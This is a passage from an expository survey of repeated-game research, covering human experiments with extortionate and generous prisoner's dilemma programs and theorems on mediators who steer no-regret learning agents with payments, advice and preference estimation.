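| Mildly generous | 1.5 | 1 / 0.077 / 1 / 0.154 | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 3 | 1 / 0.182 / 1 / 0.364 | 16 | €0.237 |

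Students could earn the most by always cooperating, whichever program they faced. If they had done so, the extortionate programs would have earned more than the generous ones. The extortionate programs did earn more than the students they played, as the theory predicts. But students cooperated with them in only 34.2 percent of rounds, compared with 67.7 percent for the generous programs, so the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it went from 30 to 40 percent, a change that was not statistically significant.

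Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment. A student who cooperated 10 percent less with the strong extortioner lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the students also said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

But reciprocity alone could explain much of the difference. Across the experiment, students cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after the program cooperated and 22.0 percent of the time after it defected. A player who followed only these two rates would cooperate in about 33 percent of rounds against the strong extortioner and 65 percent against the strongly generous program, which is close to what happened. Such a player would cooperate less with an extortioner because it defects more often, without considering fairness. Fairness could still be a motive, since people may reciprocate because they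 want fairness.

The follow-up *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested whether extortion succeeds when people have more time or know that they are playing a program. In the experiment, 256 students played against one of the two strong programs for either 60 or 500 rounds, and only some were told that their opponent was a computer. The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when students played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. In that condition, it averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program averaged 2.26, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3. Students cooperated about equally often with both programs, and their cooperation with the extortionate one rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100.

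The generous program earned more than the extortionate one against students who didn't know they were playing a program, in both the shorter and the longer games. When students did know, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds. So people can approach the behaviour that Chen and Zinger's theorem predicts for self-interested learners, but only slowly and incompletely, and in this experiment only when they knew they were playing a program. A company whose trading program extorts customers might therefore do worse if the customers think it is a person.

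People also extort each other when they have an incentive to. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds. In some pairs, one or both players could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 percent more than their partner. Players cooperated in 55 percent of rounds without the bonus and in 35 percent with it. Those who behaved like extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players in pairs without a bonus, so extortion was profitable only once the bonus was added. An outside party that rewards players for outperforming each other can therefore unintentionally make extortion profitable.

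The power to choose partners can have a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace a co-player. The 13 who behaved extortionately cooperated 37 percent of the time, while their co-players cooperated 59 percent of the time. These 13 earned 27.1 cents, compared with 16.1 cents for their co-players and 22.1 cents for the 16 others who could replace a co-player.

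*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) compared social dilemmas in which extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium with others in which it can't. Subjects tried to extort in both kinds of game but succeeded only where an equilibrium supported it. In the other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

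## A mediator who pays no-regret learners

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can reward a learning partner only through its own moves, and whether this steers the partner depends on how the partner learns. A mediator who can pay the agents is less constrained. Zhang and colleagues prove that the mediator can steer any agents to a Nash equilibrium of its choice, with an average payment that falls towards zero, as long as the agents' average regret also falls towards zero. But if the mediator wants behaviour that isn't an equilibrium, such as cooperation in the one-round donation game, it has to keep paying indefinitely.

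### The steering problem

The players repeat the same game for T rounds, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The mediator knows the game, including everyone's payoffs, and has a target, which for now is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. It also knows an upper limit on each player's regret that grows more slowly than T, but it doesn't know which learning algorithms the players use. In every round, the mediator sets a payment to each player for each possible outcome. These payments can only add to payoffs. Each player's regret is calculated with these payments included in their payoffs.

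Steering succeeds if the average payment each player receives and the directness gap both go to zero as T grows. Offers that nobody collects don't count toward the average payment. The directness gap measures the distance from the target. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the absolute difference between how often the outcome occurs and how often it would occur under the target. In a single-stage game with a target of this kind, the gap is twice the share of rounds in which at least one player departs from the target.

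A mediator with unlimited money could pay players to do anything, so Zhang and colleagues consider two budgets, a cap on what a player can receive in any one round and a cap on the total over all rounds.

### Paying for stag

In one stag hunt, two players get 1 each if both hunt stag. Hunting hare always gives 0.75, and hunting stag alone gives 0. The game has two pure Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than 75 percent of the time, so learners who start by choosing each action half the time move towards hare.

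The mediator pays a player only for hunting stag. It pays a small bonus α every time, plus compensation of 1 if the partner hunted hare. With α = 0.1, a player's total income is:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Hunt hare | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Stag is now strictly dominant, since it pays 0.35 more than hare whatever the partner does. Each hare hunt therefore adds exactly 0.35 to a player's regret. If that regret is at most 100 points (the square root of T) after 10,000 rounds, the player has hunted hare at most 285 times. Compensating the partner for those hunts costs the mediator less than 0.03 per round, averaged over all 10,000 rounds, so most of its spending goes on the bonus.

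In this game the mediator could leave out the bonus, because stag would still be better than hare by 0.25. Over 10,000 rounds, each player would then hunt hare at most 400 times and receive an average payment of at most 0.04. Over a million rounds, the limits would be 4,000 times and 0.004. The mediator would still offer compensation in every round, but would pay nothing when both players hunt stag.

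The bonus matters when a player can deviate from the target equilibrium without losing anything. If hare paid 1 instead of 0.75, compensation alone would act as an equalizer, giving each player 1 whatever either of them did. A learner could then hunt hare forever without regret. Any positive bonus breaks the tie, so a scheme meant to work for every game has to include one.

Its size involves a trade-off. A large bonus teaches the players quickly but is expensive to keep paying. Suppose the mediator can count only on an advantage of α for the target action, and regret is at most √T. Each player then departs from the target at most √T/α times, so in a two-player game the average payment to each is at most

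α + 1/(α√T)

This bound is smallest at α = T^(−1/4), where it equals 2T^(−1/4). Over 10,000 rounds, the bonus is then 0.1, each player deviates in at most 10 percent of rounds, and payments average at most 0.2 per round. Over 100 million rounds, the figures are 0.01, 1 percent and 0.02. Zhang and colleagues prove the same rate for any number of players, with larger constants that they did not try to optimise. No single payment exceeds 1 + α, so a constant cap per round is enough in single-stage games.

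### Why the total has to grow

In these examples the average payment shrinks but the total keeps rising, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no scheme can avoid this. Their proof uses a coordination game with a better and a worse equilibrium. Suppose the mediator has a total budget of B points, and the players' regret over T rounds may grow as fast as 2√T. After the first B² rounds, the players choose the worse equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the current offers. When it isn't, they choose some behaviour that makes the mediator pay more than half a point. This can happen fewer than 2B times before the budget runs out.

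The players' regret stays within its limit throughout, yet they spend all but B² + 2B rounds in the worse equilibrium. With a budget of 100 points, the mediator can keep them out of it for at most 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts. Ordinary learning algorithms are unlikely to behave this way, but a mediator that assumes only that the players have low regret can't rule it out.

### When the mediator sees only the path of play

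In a game with several stages, a strategy specifies an action for every situation a player might face, but playing the game once reveals only the actions along a single path. Zhang and colleagues distinguish full feedback, where the mediator observes the players' whole strategies, from trajectory feedback, where it observes only the path played.

With full feedback, a scheme much like the one for the stag hunt works. The mediator pays a small bonus for following the target and adjusts each player's payment to give it the incentives it would have if all the others followed the target. The mediator also adds an amount that the player can't influence, to keep the total payment from being negative. No payment exceeds 3.

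With trajectory feedback, no constant cap works for every game. The proof uses a stag hunt with n players and n + 1 equally likely events. In each of the first n events, a different player hunts alone, and in the last, everyone hunts together. Players choose without knowing which event has happened. A lone hunter gets 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag. In a joint hunt, the players choose one after another from a random starting point. As soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing. If all choose stag, each gets 1.

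Everyone choosing stag is the best equilibrium, but suppose everyone is choosing hare. If the mediator paid a player for choosing stag when it hunts alone, it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag, because it would see the same path then. It could instead pay when a joint hunt starts with this player choosing stag and the next player choosing hare. Those payments would stop once everyone chose stag. But a joint hunt starts with a given player only 1/n as often as that player hunts alone, so the payment must be at least n/2 to make up for the 1/2 lost in solo hunts. With 100 players, that is 50 times the largest payoff in the game. Under full feedback, the mediator would know that the others were choosing hare and could pay the lone hunter only while they did.

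Any fixed cap on payments is therefore too small for some game with enough players, though it may be enough for a particular game. To get a guarantee for all games, Zhang and colleagues let the largest payment grow with T. If everyone on the path followed the target, each player gets a small bonus α. If somebody departed from it, each player who did not depart gets a large payment P, and those who did get nothing.

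This scheme can't always make the target dominant. When it can't, a player has the right incentives only if the others already follow the target. A large P solves this by making joint departures rare, since a player who departs in the same round as someone else gives up P. Each player then faces nearly the same incentives as if all the others followed the target, and α makes following it the better choice.

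The paper's table of results gives these rates, assuming that regret grows as √T:

| Setting | Target known in advance | Target computed during play |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stage games, or full feedback | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/6) |
| Several stages with trajectory feedback | T^(−1/8) | open problem |

Each rate applies to both the average payment and the directness gap. The T^(−1/8) rate is for trajectory feedback according to the table and the formal theorem, although one informal theorem in the paper's introduction labels it "full feedback". To halve the bound, the game has to last 16 times as long at T^(−1/4), 64 times as long at T^(−1/6) and 256 times as long at T^(−1/8).

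In the trajectory setting, the payments fall as T^(−1/8), while the formal theorem shows that the directness gap falls faster, as T^(−1/4). The constants matter too. For a game with only four possible outcomes, 100 million rounds and regret of √T, the prescribed bonus is 0.8 and the payment P is 40. The theorem then guarantees that the players follow the target in at least 99 percent of rounds, but its bound on average payments is 1.6 per round, which exceeds the game's maximum payoff. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that steering is possible than as an estimate of what it costs.

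The right-hand column is for a mediator that has an objective, such as the players' total payoff, and looks for the best equilibrium while steering. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, solved the open case for one broad class of equilibria, with a mediator that doesn't know the players' payoffs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mediator's payments fall as T^(−1/8) and the directness gap as T^(−1/4), but these results require a stronger assumption about the learners. The mediator gives each player a label in every round, and the player must have low regret within each set of rounds that share a label, as if it ran a separate learning algorithm for each label.

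### Targets that need advice

Payments alone can't steer players to some equilibria in which they randomise. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. A third player, who has no choices, loses 10 whenever they match. The best equilibrium for the three together is for the first two to choose at random.

Zhang and colleagues consider players who, in every round, play a pair of definite actions that neither wants to change, given the payments on offer. If no such pair exists, they play an equilibrium in which at least one randomises. These players never have any regret. When they play definite actions, they either match, which isn't the target, or fail to match because the mediator is paying each of them at least 2. The mediator can get them to randomise only by offering large payments for failing to match, and random play regularly triggers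 those payments. The mediator therefore either misses the target or keeps paying.

The mediator can solve this by advising each player privately. It tosses a coin for each player to choose between recommending A and B, then bases payments on whether the players follow their recommendations. Following the recommendation is a deterministic strategy even though the recommendation is random, so the earlier schemes apply at the same rates. When the partner chooses by a fair coin toss, A and B earn the same, so a small bonus for following the recommendation is enough to make it the better choice.

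With advice, the mediator can also steer players to more targets, because it can coordinate its recommendations. In the hawk-dove game, it could toss a coin to choose which player to tell to give way, and tell the other not to. Zhang and colleagues extend their results to all Bayes-correlated equilibria, which are the plans of advice that every player wants to follow as long as the others do.

### Steering in simulations

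Zhang and colleagues tested the trajectory scheme in four games: simplified three-player poker, a small version of Battleship, a game where a smuggler can bribe a sheriff, and one where two drivers compete for fares. They computed the best equilibrium beforehand and had every player learn with the CFR+ algorithm. The mediator paid nothing for the first ten rounds. After that, it used a fixed P and adjusted the bonus according to the players' current distance from the target. Zhang and colleagues tried four values of P for each game, the largest eight times the smallest.

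The players moved towards the best outcome in every game. In most cases a P of 8 or less was enough for them to reach the exact equilibrium after a finite number of rounds, so the growing payments in the theorem were not needed. Larger values of P worked faster but cost more. These results are encouraging, but they come from one well-behaved algorithm and don't cover the uncooperative players that the theorems also allow for.

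Yorulmaz and Başar also simulated a stag hunt, in which hunting hare yields 0.7 against a stag hunter and 0.6 against another hare hunter. In 20 runs, the players learned to follow the mediator's recommendations after their first few updates. Compensation then stopped, and each player received only the bonus. The mediator's own calculation was slower. Its recommendations started out nearly random and shifted towards stag over tens of thousands of rounds, and the players followed them.

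### What a target costs

The mediator's main device is an offer that nobody ends up collecting, an idea that goes back at least to Monderer and Tennenholtz's *K-Implementation* (2004). They consider an interested party that can't change the rules of a game or fine anyone, but can credibly promise to pay for outcomes it observes. They assume only that players avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

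In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. The fast one is worth 6 to an agent who has it alone and the slow one 4, and sharing halves either value. The interested party wants the agents to choose different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whether agent 2 chooses the fast one (13 against 4) or the slow one (6 against 2). Agent 2 does better with the slow provider whether agent 1 chooses the fast one (4 against 3) or the slow one (12 against 6). The agents therefore choose different providers, so the interested party pays nothing.

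Monderer and Tennenholtz also give a general price. To implement a single target outcome, the party must actually pay

k = the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by departing from the target alone

This is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium. Learners need slightly more, because a learner can keep using a dominated action as long as it doesn't lower the learner's payoff against what the others actually do. Zhang and colleagues add the bonus for this reason.

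In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, by contrast, the formula implies that the mediator pays 2 in every round for mutual cooperation, because each player could gain 1 by defecting. Compensating players when their partner defects doesn't help, because they would still gain by defecting when their partner cooperates.

A short argument shows that this also holds for learners. A player who had defected throughout would have saved c in every round in which it cooperated, and would have lost at most the payments it received in those rounds. Its regret is therefore at least the difference between the two, so

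payments received ≥ c × (number of times it cooperated) − regret

This applies to every scheme in which a round's payments depend only on that round's actions. With regret of at most √T, the contrast with the stag hunt (without the bonus) looks like this:

| Rounds | Stag hunt: each player receives at most | Donation game: a player who always cooperates receives at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 9,900 |
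| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 999,000 |

The average payment in the stag hunt falls from 0.04 to 0.004. In the donation game, the average payment can't stay below c, and the mediator has to pay slightly more than c to make cooperation strictly better.

Paying forever can still be worthwhile. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let payments grow in proportion to T and measure success by the mediator's own benefit minus what it pays. Suppose the mediator values each point the players earn in the donation game at w. An act of cooperation adds 2 points and costs the mediator 1, so it should pay for cooperation if w is above 1/2. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the best arrangement of this kind gives the mediator the most it can be sure of getting against no-regret learners, even if it knows the game exactly.

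The lasting cost also depends on the rule that the mediator can only add to payoffs. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) studies a designer who can also lower them. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector loses 1 and its partner loses 5. The designer changes only the outcomes with one defector, so that the defector loses 2.5 and the cooperator loses 1.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, and the designer does not need to change the payoffs when both cooperate.

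In simulations with no-regret learners, both players cooperated in 85 percent of rounds when the game lasted 10,000 rounds and in 99 percent when it lasted 10 million. The designer's average cost per round, counting changes in either direction, was 0.71 in the shorter games and 0.03 in the longer ones. A mediator that can threaten fines can therefore sustain cooperation at almost no cost, because players who cooperate never have to pay them, while a platform that can only hand out rewards has to pay for every act.

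### Tying payments to a reputation record

The mediator pays players immediately after each round for what they did in that round, regardless of their reputations. If it paid for a good reputation instead, an action in one round would affect payments in later rounds, and the guarantees for no-regret learners would no longer apply.

Suppose the mediator pays 1.2 per round to every player with a good reputation, meaning one that cooperated in the previous round. Cooperating costs 1 and brings in 1.2 in the next round. With the partner's behaviour held fixed, a constant cooperator earns 0.2 per round more than a constant defector. But the usual regret calculation treats each round's payment as already fixed by the previous round. By that measure, defecting would have saved 1 in every round, so a constant cooperator has a regret of 1 per round and a constant defector has none. Any no-regret learner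 must end up defecting in almost every round, even though it would earn more by cooperating.

The same problem affects ordinary indirect reciprocity, because help from discriminators also arrives later. But a policy-gradient learner that adds up its income over long episodes can detect the delayed reward.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, give a sharp example of the conflict. A player whose previous two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If its previous two actions differed, it earns nothing. Repeating one action forever earns 1/2 per round, and no other plan has a higher long-run average. Yet its regret is 1/2 per round, because switching in any given round would have earned 1.

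Policy regret avoids this problem by comparing a player's income with what the player would have earned by using one fixed action throughout, accounting for how others would have responded. In the reputation example, a constant cooperator has no policy regret and a constant defector has 0.2 per round. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same standard for multi-stage games.

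Whether a learner can achieve low policy regret depends on the length of the payer's memory. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) proves that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in general. But if the payer's memory is limited, a learner can achieve it by holding each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory and treating the block as a single decision. With these blocks, an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as T^(1/2) has policy regret that grows as T^(2/3).

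In the reputation example, a block of k cooperative rounds loses k and gains 1.2(k − 1) before the block ends, so cooperation looks profitable once blocks last at least seven rounds. A mediator facing these learners is therefore better off with a short record than a long one, since a rating based on a user's last 1,000 actions would require far longer blocks and much slower learning.

Arora and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of regret no longer conflict when both players in a game use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning that changing a few recent rounds barely changes the algorithms' choices. A mediator that cuts off payment after one defection is not stable in this sense.

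A mediator could keep a reputation record and still steer ordinary no-regret learners by paying players for good judgements in the same round it makes them. The record would inform other players, while the payment would again depend on the current action. Errors would make the mediator pay more. If it misjudges one action in ten, cooperating raises the chance of a good judgement from 0.1 to 0.9, so the payment for a good judgement has to exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25 to outweigh the cost of 1 for cooperating. Cooperators would receive this payment nine times out of ten, an average of at least 1.125 per act of cooperation, compared with 1 if the mediator never made mistakes.

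## Steering agents whose preferences or learning rules are unknown

To decide how much to offer, a mediator needs to know what each outcome is worth to the agents. Mediators such as platforms and regulators rarely know this, so they have to infer it from what the agents do, which also depends on how the agents learn. A learner can sometimes hide its preferences indefinitely if the mediator can act only through a player in the game, but hiding them is much harder when the mediator can make payments.

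### What a player gains by committing first

In the game below, a leader chooses Up or Down and a learner chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

The leader never does worse with Down than with Up. In a single round the learner therefore expects Down and replies with Right, and the leader gets 0.1. The leader could do better by committing in advance to a coin toss between Up and Down. Left and Right would then each earn the learner 0.5, and if it chose Left, the leader would earn 0.5 too.

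A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing first to a mix of actions, when the other player replies with its best action and breaks ties in the first player's favour. Here it is 0.5. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a leader who knows the learner's payoffs can earn an average payoff as close to this value as it likes against any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no dominated actions.

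The leader plays the same mix in every round without having to announce it, and tilts the mix slightly so that the learner is no longer indifferent. If the leader plays Up 55 percent of the time, Left earns the learner 0.55 and Right earns 0.45, so each choice of Right adds 0.1 to the learner's regret. A learner whose regret is at most 100 points after 10,000 rounds has chosen Right at most 1,000 times, and the leader has averaged at least 0.41. If the learner's regret is at most 1,000 after a million rounds, the leader has averaged at least 0.446.

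In the donation game, the leader's Stackelberg value is 0. More complicated sequences of moves, including extortionate ones, can't raise the leader's long-run average payoff above that, because a no-regret learner ends up defecting in almost every round.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues show that the Stackelberg value is also the leader's upper limit if the learner has only two actions or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. With three actions, a leader can sometimes earn much more. Their example, with one small payoff set to 0.01, is:

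| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants Bottom and Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the learner is mean-based, which means that it almost always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far, unless several are nearly tied. Multiplicative weights, one of the most common no-regret algorithms, works this way. The leader plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. The learner's running totals for its three actions are:

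| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,050 | 0 | −4,950 | 0 | Right |
| 7,500 | −2,450 | −2,500 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,950 | 0 | 0 | |

The leader earns nothing for 5,050 rounds and then 2 per round, an average of 0.99. The learner ends with a total of 0 and has no regret, because playing any single action in every round would not have earned it more. Yet Middle would have earned it 1 in each of the 4,950 rounds in which it chose Right.

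Swap regret measures this loss by comparing each action with the best alternative over only the rounds in which the learner chose it. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret goes to zero, the leader can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the leader's advantage can take very long to disappear, and that games with private information or several stages require a stronger condition.

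Finding the leader's best sequence of moves is computationally hard even when the leader knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence's payoff in every game against a mean-based learner. The problem is easy in zero-sum games, where the leader can play its best reply to the learner's current mixed strategy and fall short of the best possible total by no more than the learner's regret.

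### A learner that hides its preferences

A leader who doesn't know the learner's payoffs faces a more basic problem. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that two candidate sets of payoffs are enough to defeat any steering method. Their first candidate is the learner in the Up and Down game, which I will call the matcher because it wants Left with Up and Right with Down. The other candidate always prefers Right:

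| Leader's move | Matcher: Left / Right | Right-preferrer: Left / Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Down | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The leader's payoffs are the same as before. Its Stackelberg value is 0.5 against the matcher and 0.1 against the Right-preferrer, against whom it should always play Down.

Suppose the learner always plays Right. If it is a Right-preferrer, it has no regret, and the leader loses 0.1 each time the leader plays Up. A steering method that works against the Right-preferrer must therefore play Down in nearly every round. A matcher can also always play Right, and since the leader sees only moves, it will again play Down in nearly every round. Right is then the matcher's best action too, so the matcher has almost no regret, but the leader earns about 0.1 per round when it could have earned 0.5.

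The matcher also needs a safeguard, because always playing Right would cause it large regret against a leader who mostly plays Up. It tracks how much the leader has played Up and switches to a standard no-regret algorithm if the total passes a threshold. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar choose a threshold that the leader's experiments will probably not reach but that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

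The matcher earns nearly 1 per round by hiding its preferences, compared with about 0.5 if the leader steers it to Left.

This is a worst-case result, since the learner's threshold depends on the leader's method. It also assumes that the leader doesn't know how fast the learner's regret may grow. Suppose the leader knew that regret would stay below 10,000 points throughout a game of 100 million rounds. It could play Up for the first million rounds. A matcher could choose Right at most 10,000 times in those rounds, and a Right-preferrer could choose Left at most 100,000 times, so the leader could tell them apart. Against a Right-preferrer, the leader would lose 100,000 points by running this test, or 1 percent of what it could earn in the whole game. Knowing how fast the learner must learn can therefore be enough, at least with these two candidates.

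Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give other conditions under which steering works again. The leader needs a good estimate of which of its mixes make each learner action the best reply, and it has to keep its own mix a safe distance from the boundaries between those sets. For example, if it knows the matcher's switching point to within 2 percentage points, it can play Up 54 percent of the time and still earn about 0.46. When the learner's regret grows as √T, the leader's total shortfall grows as T^(3/4), and they show that this rate is essentially the best possible.

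The leader can obtain the estimate if it knows something about how the learner updates. An ascent learner changes its probabilities after each round to earn more against the leader's last mix. With two actions, the direction of the change shows which action is better against that mix, so the leader can use binary search to find the mix at which the better action switches. Ten trials narrow it down to about a tenth of a percentage point. Whether this approach works with more than two actions is an open question.

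Another family of algorithms, mirror ascent, allows any number of actions, but the leader must know the step sizes and the function that shapes the updates. The leader plays each of its own actions many times and works out the learner's payoffs from how much the learner's probabilities change. Both methods require the leader to see the learner's probabilities as well as its actions.

### Learning preferences through payments

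A mediator who can pay a learner can change its incentives directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measure an agent's preferences by looking for the payments that make it indifferent. These payments act as an equalizer, which is normally meant to remove incentives.

With a single agent, the mediator starts by offering 1 point for each action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent just chose and raises the others, keeping the sum constant. Suppose action A is worth 0.4 more to the agent than action B, and the mediator plans to run this procedure for 20,000 rounds. Each time the agent chooses A, the payment for A falls by 0.005 and the payment for B rises by the same amount. After 40 choices of A, the payments are 0.8 and 1.2, which exactly cancel the agent's preference. The agent may keep choosing A for a while because of its past experience, so the payments move past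 this point. They move back when it switches to B. The mediator estimates the agent's preference from the average payments over all rounds.

The proof uses the fact that the mediator's rule is a no-regret algorithm. If the mediator had offered 0.8 and 1.2 throughout, the agent would have earned the same income in every round whichever action it chose. The agent's actual average income exceeds this indifference level by at most the mediator's average regret. The agent's regret is also low, so neither action would have earned it much more than it actually got. Under the average payments, neither action is therefore worth much more than the indifference level. Neither can be worth much less, because the offers always add up to 2 and the other action would then be worth more.

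A simple binary search over payments would be less reliable because a no-regret agent may react late. An agent that has earned K points more than any single action would have earned can play any action for roughly the next K rounds and still have no regret.

This procedure also reveals whether the learner is a matcher. Suppose the mediator pays the leader to play Up and adjusts the learner's payments. The average payments for Left and Right settle near 0.5 and 1.5 if the learner is a matcher, and near 1.05 and 0.95 if it is a Right-preferrer. A learner of either type that always chose Right would push the payment for Left up to 2 and the payment for Right down to 0. Its regret would then grow by at least 1.9 points per round.

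With several agents, the mediator measures one agent at a time. It pays the others 2 points to take actions it specifies, and repeats this for every combination of those actions. The agents learn from private signals which phase they are in. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that each agent has regret of at most C√T for each signal separately, so an agent that does well in one phase still cannot ignore the payments in the next.

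The number of rounds needed to learn preferences to within ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this rate. The total payment grows in proportion to the length of the learning phase.

The mediator then steers the players with the best plan of advice and payments for the estimated game, adding 2ε plus a small bonus to the payments so that estimation errors don't tempt anyone to deviate. Its average result is within a constant times T^(−1/4) of the best possible, the same power of T as for a known target in a single-stage game. A mediator that wants cooperation in the donation game could learn each player's cost this way and pay slightly more than that cost. An assessor could use the same measurements to set up an equalizer norm, which fails if the assumed cost is wrong.

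The main practical obstacle is the number of joint outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten agents with two actions each. Yorulmaz and Başar compare the bounds for learning such a game. Leaving out constants, the factor multiplying 1/ε² is about 10^17 for the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues and about a million for Yorulmaz and Başar's method. Even the smaller factor more than doubles with each additional two-action agent.

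### Very large populations

Mean-field games avoid this growth by treating a large population as interchangeable agents, so the mediator only has to track the share of agents in each situation and what they do there. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies a mediator that knows neither the agents' rewards nor how their actions move them from one situation to another. After each round, the mediator sees the population shares and the path of one randomly chosen agent, including a noisy reading of that agent's rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give their mediator less information, so it has to infer preferences from behaviour alone.

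Suppose a city wants 80 percent of drivers to use a ring road and the rest to drive through the centre, and drivers have no preference between the two. The mediator's payments depend on how far each share is from its target. If only 60 percent use the ring road, the mediator pays 0.4 for using the ring road and nothing for the centre. At 75 percent it pays 0.1 for the ring road, and at 80 percent it pays nothing. The payments therefore move drivers toward the target, where they become indifferent again.

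The mediator doesn't know at first what the population can achieve, so it picks the most favourable model that fits its data and steers towards the best policy under that model. Either the result is as good as predicted, or the mediator uses the new data to correct the model. To limit how often the target policy changes, the mediator revises it only when its number of observations of some action in some situation has doubled.

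Because the target changes, Widmer and colleagues assume that agents have low adaptive regret, which means low regret over every stretch of rounds. Agents with only low ordinary regret could be slow to respond to a new target if they had done well under the old one. According to Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, William Brown and co-workers found that a leader can also learn to steer agents with low adaptive regret through its own moves. The matcher could not keep its secret under this assumption, because a long enough run of Up would give it large regret over that stretch.

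If agents have no rewards of their own and their adaptive regret grows as √T, the total steering gap and total payments both grow as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their averages per round therefore go to zero.

As in the donation game, the mediator has to keep paying if the agents' own preferences conflict with the target. Suppose the ring road is worth 0.2 to a driver and the centre 0.5. Without payments, everyone would take the centre, so the city has to keep paying 0.3 to each of the 80 percent on the ring road, an average of 0.24 per driver per round.

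Widmer and colleagues use a more expensive baseline, which raises the reward for every action to the highest possible value. If that value is 1, the mediator pays 0.8 for the ring road and 0.5 for the centre, or 0.74 per driver on average. Their theorem shows only that the average payment approaches this baseline, and they acknowledge that cheaper baselines may exist. The mediator also keeps paying the baseline when the target is already an equilibrium, although a mediator that knew the game could let its payments fall to zero in that case.

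### Agents that respond only to the present

No-regret algorithms usually use their whole history, which may be unrealistic for people, who tend to overweight recent experience. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma et al., 2024) instead assumes that an agent's next policy depends only on its current policy and the current rewards, including the mediator's payments. The paper calls such agents Markovian, and many policy-gradient learners fit this description.

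The mediator knows the game and has a finite list of learning rules that includes the agents' actual one. It can simulate every rule on the list, but it can't reset the real agents and try again. It wants the agents to have the desired policy after a fixed number of steps, at a reasonable cost. For one common type of policy-gradient learner, Huang and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist from any starting policy that gives every action some probability, provided the mediator has enough steps and can pay enough. If the mediator doesn't know the rule, it also needs some payments that lead to different behavior under different candidate rules.

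They tested this in a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 5 each, two gatherers get 2 each, and a gatherer paired with a stag hunter gets 4 while the hunter gets nothing. The agents' learning rate varied randomly around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the mediator had 500 steps. The table shows how often the agents ended within 0.01 of the goal, and the total cost:

| Mediator's strategy | Average learning rate 0.7 | Average learning rate 1.0 |
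|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.7 | 99% (cost 10.6) | 100% (cost 8.2) |
| Designed for 1.0 | 13% (cost 7.6) | 100% (cost 5.6) |
| Updates its belief about the rate | 87% (cost 10.5) | 99% (cost 6.1) |

A mediator nearly always fails if it wrongly assumes that agents learn quickly, and it overpays by almost half if it wrongly assumes that they learn slowly. It can mostly avoid both problems by updating its belief about how fast they learn.

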